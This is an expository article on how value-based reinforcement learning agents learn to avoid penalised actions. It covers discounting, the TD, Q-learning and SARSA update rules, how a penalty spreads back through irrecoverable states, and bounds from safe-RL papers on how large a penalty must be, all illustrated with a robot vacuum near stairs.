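# Value-based reinforcement learning for avoiding penalised behaviour, and its limits under sparse feedback

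## Rewards, penalties and value functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. A penalty is a negative reward. Designers use penalties to train an agent to avoid behaviour such as crashing, making an illegal move or giving an insulting reply. One way for the agent to learn this is to estimate how much reward and penalty each available action will bring, then choose actions with better estimates. Those estimates come from experience of penalties, so their quality depends on how often penalties arrive, how soon they follow the action, and whether anyone notices the behaviour that should be penalised.

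Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a house with a staircase. At each step the robot is in some state, which might consist of its position, its battery level and the patches that are still dirty. It picks an action, such as rolling forward, turning or heading for its dock. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, such as +1 for cleaning a dirty patch, 0 for crossing a clean one, or −100 for falling down the stairs. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run, from leaving the dock to returning or falling.

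If the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for this kind of task. Real sensors often don't provide such a state. A vacuum with a dirty floor sensor cannot tell the landing from a flat corridor, so it will apply whatever it learns about one to the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, calls this perceptual aliasing. The usual remedy is to base the choice on past observations as well as the present one.

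The agent's aim is the total reward over time, which may mean accepting a small loss now. The return, written G, is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also gives more weight to what comes sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

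Discounting shrinks future penalties in the same way. A penalty of 100 that lies twenty steps ahead counts as about 82 when γ is 0.99, about 12 when γ is 0.9, and nothing when γ is 0. γ can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, the horizon is about two seconds. That may be long enough for a robot vacuum to avoid a staircase, but far too short for it to avoid running out of battery far from its charger. When episodes have a known, finite length, designers can set γ to 1.

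### The value of a state and of an action

The same action from the same state can lead to different returns because wheels slip and people move chairs. The agent therefore uses the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes. The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a), or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

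Suppose a dirty strip runs along the top stair. Cleaning it earns +5, carries a 10% chance of a fall with its penalty of 100, and ends the run either way. Then

Q(landing, clean the strip) = 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.

Turning back and ending the run earns nothing, so its value is 0. An agent that chooses the action with the higher value therefore turns back and leaves the strip dirty, even though nine out of ten attempts to clean it would have gone well.

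Computing a value does not require adding up the whole future each time. The return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and the same relation holds for the averages. This is the Bellman equation. For an agent following a fixed policy it reads

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, including any randomness in the policy. In words: a state is worth the reward the agent expects to collect on leaving it, plus the discounted worth of wherever it ends up. For an agent that will choose the best action at every later step, the version for action values is

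Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ],

with the maximum running over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose the robot is in a doorway one step before the landing, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for crossing. If its policy is always to clean the strip, the landing has a value of −5 and entering it has a value of 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. If it cleans the strip half the time, these values are −2.5 and −2.25. If it always turns back, both are 0. The estimate of danger therefore extends back to the doorway, where nothing bad can happen yet, and its size depends on what the robot will do at the stairs.

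An action value depends on both the action and the policy, so it becomes outdated when the policy changes. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) notes that, in practice, a policy change does not automatically update the estimate. The estimate stays the same until further training corrects it. Learning rules such as Q-learning make these corrections after each step, using a target based on the Bellman equation.

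### Choosing by action value

The agent compares the action values, Q, of the actions available in its current state and takes the action with the highest value, which is called the greedy choice. Each value already includes any expected penalty, weighted by how likely it is and how far ahead it lies, so the agent accounts for the penalty before it acts.

A purely greedy agent may never discover that it has misjudged an action, because it never tries actions it rates poorly. Agents in training therefore explore, sometimes taking actions that look worse than the best. According to *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values, given suitable step sizes, if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Meeting this condition is undesirable when some actions bring penalties, because the agent has to keep taking them.

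An agent's exploration method affects how often it is penalised. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions on the landing, the robot cleans the strip on 5% of its visits and falls about once in 200. Raising the penalty tenfold would not change these rates, because the random choice does not depend on the actions' values. Boltzmann exploration picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. With τ = 1 and values of −5 for cleaning the strip and 0 for the alternative, the robot cleans the strip on about 0.7% of its visits and falls about once in 1,500. Both calculations assume the value estimates are already accurate. Neither method protects the robot before it has any experience of the stairs.

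A single value also doesn't show how risky an action is. An action that always gives a reward of −5 has the same value as one that gives a reward of 5 with a 10% chance of losing a further 100. A greedy agent is indifferent between them, even if its owner prefers one. This is one reason some designers record penalties separately from rewards.

In a small problem, the robot can store its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. With 400 floor positions, 10 battery levels and 4 actions, the table has 16,000 entries. A robot that steers by camera faces more possible images than any table could hold, so it needs function approximation. This means calculating each estimate from the state using a formula with adjustable parameters, nowadays usually a neural network. The main advantage is generalisation, since a fall down one staircase also lowers the estimates for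 other staircases that look like it. But a patterned rug that resembles stairs may wrongly get a low estimate too. Some mathematical guarantees are also lost. Murphy warns that Q-learning, which is well behaved with tables, may diverge under approximation, meaning that its estimates drift away from the true values instead of settling on them.

### Methods with and without a value function

The methods described so far are value-based: the agent learns only value estimates and uses them to choose its actions. Other methods train the policy directly. The policy is usually a network that gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out well and lowers the probability of those that turn out badly.

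Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates values, which are used to judge how well an action turned out. A common measure is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For the robot that cleans the strip half the time, the landing has a value of −2.5, so cleaning has an advantage of −2.5 and turning back has an advantage of +2.5. Training therefore shifts probability from cleaning to turning back. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of a critic. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the critic supplies a baseline that makes the actor's updates less noisy. In methods such as soft actor-critic, the actor trains directly to maximise the critic's output. Labels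 vary between authors, and Murphy classes both algorithms as "policy-based".

Critic-free methods do not learn a value function. The oldest, REINFORCE, uses the return the agent obtained instead of an estimate. This return is right on average but very noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common in training language models, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. If one response in a group of eight receives a penalty of 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is −0.125. The penalised response is then 0.875 below the mean, and each of the others is 0.125 above it. If none of the eight receives the penalty, all the differences are zero and the group provides no training signal about the penalty.

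Whether an expected penalty can be looked up depends on the training method. A value-based agent has an estimate for every action it considers, which combines expected penalties with expected reward. PPO trains a critic but does not use it to choose actions, so what the finished agent has learned about penalties is in its action probabilities. An agent trained without a critic may avoid the stairs just as reliably, but it never has an estimate of how bad they are.

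Whether methods with a critic learn better than those without one depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues find that value-based and actor-critic methods dominate in classical problems, because critic-free updates are noisy, while critic-free methods have become the default for language models. They attribute this difference to two things: a trainer can easily sample many responses to the same prompt, which averages out the noise, and a critic is typically as large as the language model, which doubles the memory needed. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of experience. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's estimates, and matched versions that relied on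 them lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. If the same pattern holds for penalties, a critic should help most where experience is hard to obtain, such as when each lesson requires a real accident, though the comparison did not test that case.

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whether they plan with a learned model. The methods above are model-free, meaning they adjust values or policies directly from experience. A model-based agent first learns to predict the next state and reward that follow each action, then uses those predictions to choose what to do. It can simulate sequences of actions, or it can use value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly. Each full sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its starting size in 22 sweeps,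 and the robot doesn't have to move during any of them. Murphy argues that models can reduce the number of real interactions needed. A robot vacuum that can predict where its wheels will go can predict a fall before it has ever fallen, provided its model is right about the edge of the stairs and the penalty for falling.

### Four conditions that go by overlapping names

Feedback about penalties can be poor in different ways, and the literature does not keep the names apart.

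| Condition | In the vacuum's case | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties are rare | The robot falls once in a thousand runs | Sparse |
| Penalties come late | A ribbon it swallows early in the run jams the brush an hour later | Delayed |
| One score covers a whole episode | The owner marks each evening's cleaning good or bad | Sparse, or trajectory feedback |
| Someone has to pay to see the penalty | Scratches show only if the owner moves the furniture | Costly |

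Researchers use "sparse" in two senses. Murphy uses it for a reward that is zero for almost all states and actions. Yang and colleagues use it for the score that a language model receives at the end of a response, even though every response can receive one. The second sense is widespread. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) treats a reward that comes only at the final step as the extreme case of a sparse-reward task, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which deals with language models acting as agents, uses the phrase "sparse trajectory-level outcomes".

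The two senses of "sparse" describe different problems. If the owner scores the robot once each evening, a thousand runs of 2,000 steps each yield a thousand scores, and the difficulty is working out how much each step contributed to its run's score. If the robot falls in one run out of a thousand, the same runs yield about one penalty, attached to the step at which it went over the edge. There is little doubt about what caused that penalty, but there is hardly any data to learn from.

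Pignatelli and colleagues point out that rare penalties also get confused with late ones. When effects are delayed, actions may still affect outcomes regularly, but later. When effects are sparse, the agent's actions make little difference to the outcome except in a few instances. Their formal measure of sparsity is how much knowing the agent's action changes the forecast of the return, on average, under the policy that makes this change largest. The problem is sparse if even this maximum is tiny. The example of the ribbon and the brush need not be sparse in this sense, since every ribbon may jam the brush. It is difficult because an hour of cleaning that did not cause the jam comes between the ribbon and the penalty.

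Scoring whole episodes is often a deliberate choice. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies yes-or-no feedback on whole episodes, noting that it is easier to call a self-driving car's complete drive good or bad than to grade every moment of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes a more informative score, equal to the sum of all the rewards in the episode. A run with 60 clean patches and one fall would then score −40, with no sign of which step lost the hundred points. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, dividing an episode into equal segments and giving one signal for each.

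A penalty still counts when the agent doesn't observe it. An agent that observes a reward of zero learns that the step brought no penalty, but an agent that observes no reward can't tell whether it was penalised, even if it has just scratched the floor. In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always observe the reward by accepting a deduction from its return. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) allows for a harder case, in which some rewards may never be observable, whatever the agent does.

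More frequent feedback of other kinds does not solve this problem. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end, where the agent can see a coin's value only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about anything untested takes the near coin without pushing the button, so it never sees the coin's value and never revises its assumption. They then consider adding a visible penalty at every empty cell that increases with distance from the large coin, so that the agent gets informative feedback everywhere. The agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

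## How a penalty spreads back to the actions that lead to it

A penalty often arrives some steps after the agent's mistake. For example, a robot may roll off a ledge because it turned onto a ramp several moves earlier and could no longer avoid the fall. To avoid falling again, it needs a low value estimate for that turn. Most value-based methods produce one by moving each action's estimate towards the estimate for whatever comes next, so the effect of the penalty spreads backwards. In the basic form of these methods, it takes roughly one more fall for the effect to spread back each step, and sometimes it never reaches the mistake.

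### Learning from the next estimate

The basic form of the relay is temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It then changes its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the new estimate of the value of s, r + γV(s′), and the previous estimate, V(s). The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes. If s′ ends the episode, its value counts as 0. The agent can learn this way before the episode ends. But each update passes back to s only the reward r and what the estimate for s′ already contains.

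There are two common ways of learning action values. Q-learning uses

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of a single action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it picked that action at random in order to explore. (The name lists what the update needs: state, action, reward, state, action.) So Q-learning estimates how well things would go if the agent always chose the best action from the next step onwards, and SARSA estimates how well they go given how the agent currently behaves.

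### Three falls on a ramp

At A, a robot can turn back or take a ramp. The ramp leads to B, then to C, then to a fall with a penalty of 100. The robot cannot stop on the ramp, so its only action at B and C is to roll on. All other rewards are 0 and γ is 0.9. Rolling on from C is therefore worth −100, and rolling on from B is worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90. Taking the ramp at A is worth 0.9 × (−90) = −81, while turning back is worth 0.

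Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and takes the ramp each time. Q-learning and SARSA give the same numbers here, because the action the robot takes at B and C is also the best one.

| | Ramp, at A | Roll on, at B | Roll on, at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After fall 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| After fall 2 | 0 | −22.5 | −75 |
| After fall 3 | −10.1 | −45 | −87.5 |
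| True value | −81 | −90 | −100 |

On the first run, the updates at A and B change nothing, because each move leads to a state with an estimate of 0. Only the last move, from C, produces an error, and half of that error goes into the estimate at C, which becomes −50. On the second run, the robot moves from B to C again, and the estimate at B becomes half of 0.9 × (−50), or −22.5. The estimate at A first changes on the third run, when it becomes half of 0.9 × (−22.5), or about −10.1.

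So the first two falls don't change the robot's estimates at the only place where it has a choice. After the third, a greedy robot turns back, and the ramp's estimate stays at about −10 because the robot no longer takes the ramp. If it had kept taking the ramp, it would have needed nine falls in total to bring the estimate within 10% of the true value.

Each extra move on the ramp delays the first warning by one fall and multiplies it by αγ, which is 0.45 here. On a ramp of ten moves, the first warning against taking the ramp comes on the tenth fall and is about −0.04, while the true value of taking it is about −39.

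### States with no way out

B and C are irrecoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Its example is a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) defines the opposite case, a viable state, as one from which at least one policy stays safe forever.

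Irrecoverable states are hard to list in advance. An engineer can usually name the violations, such as a collision or a robot on its back, but Thomas and colleagues point out that naming the states that lead inevitably to them requires knowing how the system moves. They leave the agent to learn which states these are. Whether a state is irrecoverable can also depend on more than location. In the driving example in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), the curb is unsafe, and a car near it is in an irrecoverable state only if it is going too fast.

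These states differ in how soon the failure comes. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the agent will fail within k steps whatever it does. The smallest such k is 1 for C and 2 for B. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure comes within some fixed number of steps from every irrecoverable state in the task, which rules out states where failure is certain but can take arbitrarily long. The time the car needs to brake to a halt limits how far ahead it has to look.

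Once the robot is on the ramp, it has no decisions left to make, so an accurate estimate does not help it there. The estimates at B and C are useful only because they carry the penalty back to A, the last state where the robot can still avoid the fall.

### How one safe exit stops the warning

If we add a brake at C, the robot can either roll on and fall or stop safely for a reward of 0. The estimated value of rolling on still approaches −100. But Q-learning's update at B uses the maximum of the two values at C, which is 0. The move from B to C therefore keeps its value of 0, and so does the ramp at A.

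Q-learning passes a penalty back through a state only if every action there is bad. A single good action is enough for it to pass a reward back. If rolling on from C earned a reward of 100 instead of a penalty of 100, the maximum would be 100 and the ramp's true value would be +81, however bad the other action was.

This is correct for a robot that always brakes at C, but too optimistic for one that sometimes doesn't. Suppose the robot explores by rolling on from C 5% of the time. Under SARSA, C is worth 0.05 × (−100) = −5 on average, the move from B to C is worth −4.5, and taking the ramp is worth about −4. If another action at A is worth 0, a SARSA agent will stay off the ramp, while a Q-learning agent will be indifferent.

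SARSA's estimates fluctuate and match these values only on average. The target for B's move is 0 on nineteen visits in twenty and −90 on the other. With a learning rate of 0.5, one slip takes the estimate from 0 to −45, and each safe visit afterwards halves it. A smaller learning rate steadies the estimate but slows learning everywhere. A variant called Expected SARSA averages over the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, so its target is always −4.5 once the estimates at C are right.

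Q-learning and SARSA behave differently in Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking experiment. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each move has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both methods choose actions ε-greedily, with ε = 0.1, and learn without discounting. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

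The Q-learning agent finds the best path but still collects less reward during training, because it keeps falling off the cliff. There are four possible moves, so a random move takes it over the edge on 2.5% of the steps it spends beside the cliff. It has to pass ten such squares, so it falls on roughly one in every five crossings. Each of these squares has a safe action, so the value it learns for walking there never reflects those falls. If the experimenter gradually reduced ε to zero, both agents would end up on the short path.

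Q-learning's estimate is the right one if the robot trains in a simulator and stops exploring before it goes to work, because falls during training then do no damage. If each training fall breaks a real robot, SARSA's estimate is closer to what the owner needs.

Even with enough exploration, an agent may fail to use an exit because it is not good enough at the manoeuvre. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports tests of recovery policies, which are trained separately and take over when a robot gets into trouble. When replayed from states that the trained robot actually got into, these policies succeeded 97 to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Go1, but only 70 to 91% on another, Ant, in one representative run for each. On Ant, plain PPO and two earlier methods that used recovery all failed to learn the task, with 38,000 to 55,000 falls each. The paper's explanation is that an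 agent which relies on an unreliable rescue keeps going back into danger and never learns to stay out of it. *SafeExplorer*'s own method reached the target score in all ten runs, with at most about a tenth as many falls as the methods that relied on recovery.

Many of those states may well be recoverable by the definition above, since some sequence of actions would save the robot. But if we calculate their value by assuming the best action at every step of the recovery, we will overestimate how safe they are for this robot.

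### Ways to move the warning faster

The delay on the ramp comes from updating each estimate once per run, using only the next one. There are several ways round this.

The simplest method is to wait until the episode ends and use the whole return as the target, which is known as a Monte Carlo method. After the first fall, the returns from C, B and A are −100, −90 and −81. With a learning rate of 0.5, the ramp's estimate goes straight to −40.5, whereas one-step updates need five falls to reach that level. However, the agent learns nothing until the episode ends, so the method can't be used for tasks that never end. Each return also depends on every later action and chance event, including ones unrelated to the ramp, so the estimates are noisier, especially over long delays.

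Eligibility traces are a compromise between the one-step rule and using the whole return. The agent keeps a number, the trace, for each state-action pair. The trace goes up by 1 when the agent takes that action in that state, then is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes all the estimates in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, γλ is 0.81, so at the moment of the first fall the traces at C, B and A are 1, 0.81 and 0.66. The error of −100 changes the three estimates to −50, −40.5 and −32.8. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 gives the same result on the ramp as using the whole return.

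Traces need more memory and computation, about twice as much for a neural network, and λ needs tuning. On small test problems, intermediate values of λ have generally worked best, and performance has dropped sharply close to 1. Traces also fit awkwardly with Q-learning, whose values describe an agent that always picks the best action. The original method for combining the two, Watkins's Q(λ), therefore resets the traces to zero whenever the agent explores. If the robot at C can brake but rolls on to explore, the penalty for falling lowers only the estimate for rolling on at C, as in the one-step case.

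The agent can instead learn more from each fall by storing its steps in a replay buffer and repeating the updates later. Two more passes through the record of the first fall would give the numbers in the table, with A at −10.1, and the robot would have fallen once instead of three times. If the agent goes through the record backwards, starting at C, one pass is enough. But most agents sample their buffers at random and may take a long time to draw the three relevant steps in a useful order. SARSA also has a problem with replay, because the next action in an old record came from an older policy.

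If a robot has learned a model by recording where each move leads, it can use value iteration after one fall to obtain −100, −90 and −81 before its next run. Dyna-Q mixes real steps with simulated updates from a learned model. In a small maze with a reward at the exit, an agent without simulated updates took about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route. With 5 simulated updates per real step it took about five, and with 50 it took about three. Prioritised sweeping saves computation by working backwards from estimates that have just changed, which on the ramp means going from C to B to A.

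The model may be wrong. The robot discovers a drop missing from the model by falling, but it may never discover that a drop in the model doesn't exist, because it stays away from that place.

Thomas and colleagues use a model mainly because it can predict falls before they happen, whereas a model-free agent has to experience some violations first, even when the engineer could have defined a violation in advance. Their algorithm trains several neural-network models of how the robot moves, then simulates short runs from states in the replay buffer and penalises any that end in a violation. The critic learns from both the simulated and the real steps. In tests on simulated running robots, the algorithm earned rewards comparable to those of several model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations.

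The length of the simulated runs is a compromise. They should be longer than the time to failure, or the simulation can end before the fall affects the estimates. But each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors build up over longer runs. The team tried 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. Runs this short are fine for a robot losing its balance, but not for a cleaning robot that picks up a ribbon an hour before its brush jams.

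A person could also tell the agent which states are hopeless. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) does this for irreversible states, which the agent can't leave without a person's help. Any action that leads into one gets a reward slightly below the lowest reward in the task. Since every later state is irreversible too, the value from that point on is already known, and the agent can learn it directly instead of waiting for it to pass back step by step. In the ramp example, labelling B would penalise the choice at A the first time the robot made it. People have to supply the labels, but only a few are needed. A run that has become irreversible stays that way, so the method can find the turning point by binary search, which takes about ten labels for a run of 1,000 steps.

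### Untried actions with neutral estimates

In the ramp example, B and C had only one action each, which made it easier for the penalty to spread back. Suppose instead that each has four actions, such as different ways of steering, and that all of them lead down the ramp to the same fall. Every estimate starts at 0, and the robot always acts greedily.

After the first fall, one action at C has an estimate of −50 and the other three are still at 0. The maximum is 0, so no penalty passes back to B. The robot has to fall four times to try every action at C, and four more times to lower all four estimates at B. The estimate for the ramp first drops below 0 on the ninth fall, reaching the same −10.1 that took three falls before. With n actions in each state, this takes 2n + 1 falls. Untried actions keep their initial estimate of 0, as if they were harmless, so a single one keeps the maximum at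 0 even in a state where every action leads to a fall.

Replay doesn't help, because the buffer has no record of actions the robot hasn't taken. Basic Dyna-Q doesn't either, because it simulates only actions the agent has already tried in that state. A neural network usually does better, because it generalises from one steering angle to similar ones. But the maximum then picks whichever action the network overestimates most. This happens even when the agent has tried every action. If four actions are all truly worth −50 and the estimates scatter around that figure, the highest estimate will usually be above −50, and Q-learning passes that estimate back. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by learning two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

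Low initial estimates would cause the opposite problem. If everything untried starts at −100, hopeless states no longer look safe, but braking at C doesn't look safe either, and a greedy robot that has found any tolerable routine will never try it.

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) proposes A-learning as an alternative, which avoids averaging by replacing values with permanent danger flags. An action gets a flag if it produces an aversive signal or leads to a state where every action already has a flag. This is a yes-or-no version of Q-learning's condition for passing back a penalty. On the original ramp, the flag would still reach A on the third trip, but without weakening. Untried actions count as allowed, so with four actions in each state the flag would still take nine trips to reach A.

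Ameloot bases the case against averaging on an action whose reward alternates between +5 for 800 uses and −10 for the next 800. In a simulation with a constant learning rate, Q-learning's estimate for this action kept rising and falling with the reward. A-learning would flag the action permanently at the first −10. Ameloot also proves that A-learning will not flag any action in a set that avoids aversive signals forever.

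That guarantee is strong, but it requires a task in which perfect avoidance is possible. If every action carries a small chance of harm, an agent that follows the rule for long enough will flag every action. A flag also doesn't show how likely or severe the harm is, so the agent cannot weigh a one-in-a-million chance of falling against the benefit of a day's cleaning.

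## How large a penalty has to be

An agent that weighs a penalty against its rewards may still choose the penalised behaviour if the penalty is too small. In the example of the dirty strip on the top stair, a penalty of 100 made the robot turn back. With a penalty of 20, cleaning the strip has an expected value of 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, so a robot with perfect estimates will clean it and fall one time in ten. The break-even penalty is 50. Below that, more training won't stop the robot from cleaning the strip, because cleaning it has a higher expected value than turning back.

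Raising the penalty can prevent most collisions and still leave the agent too close to danger. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not sense. The arm could pass straight through a pillar, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside it, and still did so in 6.5% of runs after training. Raising the penalty to 10 cut this to 1.0%. But the penalty was zero everywhere outside the pillars, so training did little to move the arm further from them, and its average clearance rose only from 9.6 to 17.3 mm. Hao then tested the arms on pillars with a radius of 55 mm instead of 30. Only 2 of the 10 arms trained with the larger penalty reached the target safely at least half the time. Adding a penalty that began 80 mm from the surface and grew as the arm came closer gave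 an average clearance of 48 mm, and all 30 arms trained this way met that standard on the wider pillars. Their paths were about 19% longer.

### A bound based on the time to failure

A fall from the stair happens at once, but when failure is delayed, the agent can collect reward first, and discounting shrinks the penalty. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough in the worst case. They assume that each action has one fixed result, that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that a fatal action leads to failure within H steps. After failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever.

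The most that a fatal action can be worth is r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever:

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

The least that a safe action can be worth, if the agent stays safe afterwards, is r_min for ever, or r_min/(1 − γ). The fatal action is always worse if the first amount is below the second, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Designers more often charge a penalty once and end the episode. Receiving −C for ever is worth −C/(1 − γ), so the equivalent one-off penalty is p = C/(1 − γ). With rewards from 0 to 1, the bound gives these figures:

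| Steps to failure, H | C per step, γ = 0.99 | One-off p, γ = 0.99 | One-off p, γ = 0.9 | One-off p, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 19 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 170 | 380,000 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 6 × 10^46 | 1,700 |

As γ approaches 1, the required one-off penalty approaches H, the most reward an agent can collect before an unavoidable failure. When γ is lower, the penalty must exceed H to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a failure 1,000 steps away, the required penalty is too large to be useful.

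The level of the rewards matters as well as their range. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the one-off penalty rises from 11 to 111 if every step earns between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, because failing now ends a stream of negative rewards that could add up to −100. If every step earns between 1 and 2, the formula gives a negative C, so the agent needs no penalty because losing all its future reward is enough to deter it. Simulated walking robots often receive a constant reward for staying upright, known as an alive bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the reward would not already favour safety.

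### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for penalties applied once. They compare a constrained problem, in which the agent looks for the highest return among policies that never fail, with a penalised problem, in which it may use any policy but incurs a penalty p if it fails. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, T, then for any penalty above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure wherever possible and is also optimal for the constrained problem.

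A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty p doesn't change its return. Once an agent enters an irrecoverable state, each extra unit of penalty lowers its return from that state by at least γ^T. A large enough penalty therefore makes every failing policy worse than the best safe one, and raising it further doesn't change which policy is best.

The factor γ^T also makes the threshold grow exponentially with the delay. To offset a given advantage of failing, the penalty has to be 1/γ^T times as large, so each extra step of delay multiplies the required penalty by 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 it doubles about every 69 steps, and with γ = 0.9 about every 7.

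One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to five seconds. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls. Suppose it discounts a reward one second away to 37% of its value. By the paper's formula, the penalty for landing must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, about 295 if it lasts five, and about 44,000 if it lasts ten.

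Giving the robot a longer horizon reduces the penalty it needs only up to a point. For the one-second fall, a robot with a horizon of 0.2 seconds instead of one second needs a penalty of 59. With a two-second horizon it needs 4.3, but as the horizon lengthens further, the required penalty rises towards 6. This is because a robot with a long horizon counts the full loss from crossing the shelf, which it can avoid by driving off the edge.

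The required penalty also depends on what else the designer rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for being in the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite receives 1 whenever it is near the target height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect that reward when it is already doomed. Deducting reward for thrust and high speed instead raises the figure to 136, because some safe states then have lower values than doomed ones. Designers often add rewards and deductions like these to speed up learning, and each one can raise the penalty needed for safety.

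Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two causally linked failures. For example, a robot vacuum that takes one step per second might swallow a ribbon that jams its brush an hour later. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound of Thomas and colleagues requires a one-off penalty of about 5 × 10^17 for the jam. If a sensor detected the ribbon within ten steps and triggered the penalty then, a penalty of 11 would be enough.

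### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that each action has one fixed result. With random results, every policy may have some chance of failing, in which case a penalty lowers the value of careful actions too. If the careful action has a 1% chance of a fall and the reckless one 3%, raising the penalty by 100 lowers the careful action's value by 1 and the reckless one's by 3, so the gap still widens, but only by 2.

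Thomas and colleagues outline a version of their bound for random outcomes, but no penalty satisfies its conditions when rewards range from 0 to 1. It requires qγ^H to exceed p, where p now stands for the risk that separates safe actions from fatal ones and q for the smallest chance that a fatal action leads to failure within H steps. They note that q cannot be larger than p, so qγ^H cannot exceed p. Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty alone works poorly when the designer permits some fixed amount of risk.

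Another assumption is that the agent knows the exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network only approximates those values. Learned value estimates can also fade once the agent stops receiving penalties, however large the penalties were.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the penalty. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) studies a penalty that grows with the distance outside a permitted region. At any finite weight, such a penalty still permits excursions, because a brief, slight one incurs almost no penalty. Similarly, *CSPO* (2026) notes that quadratic penalties on excess cost typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. In the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, by contrast, a failure incurs the full penalty p however narrowly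 the agent fails.

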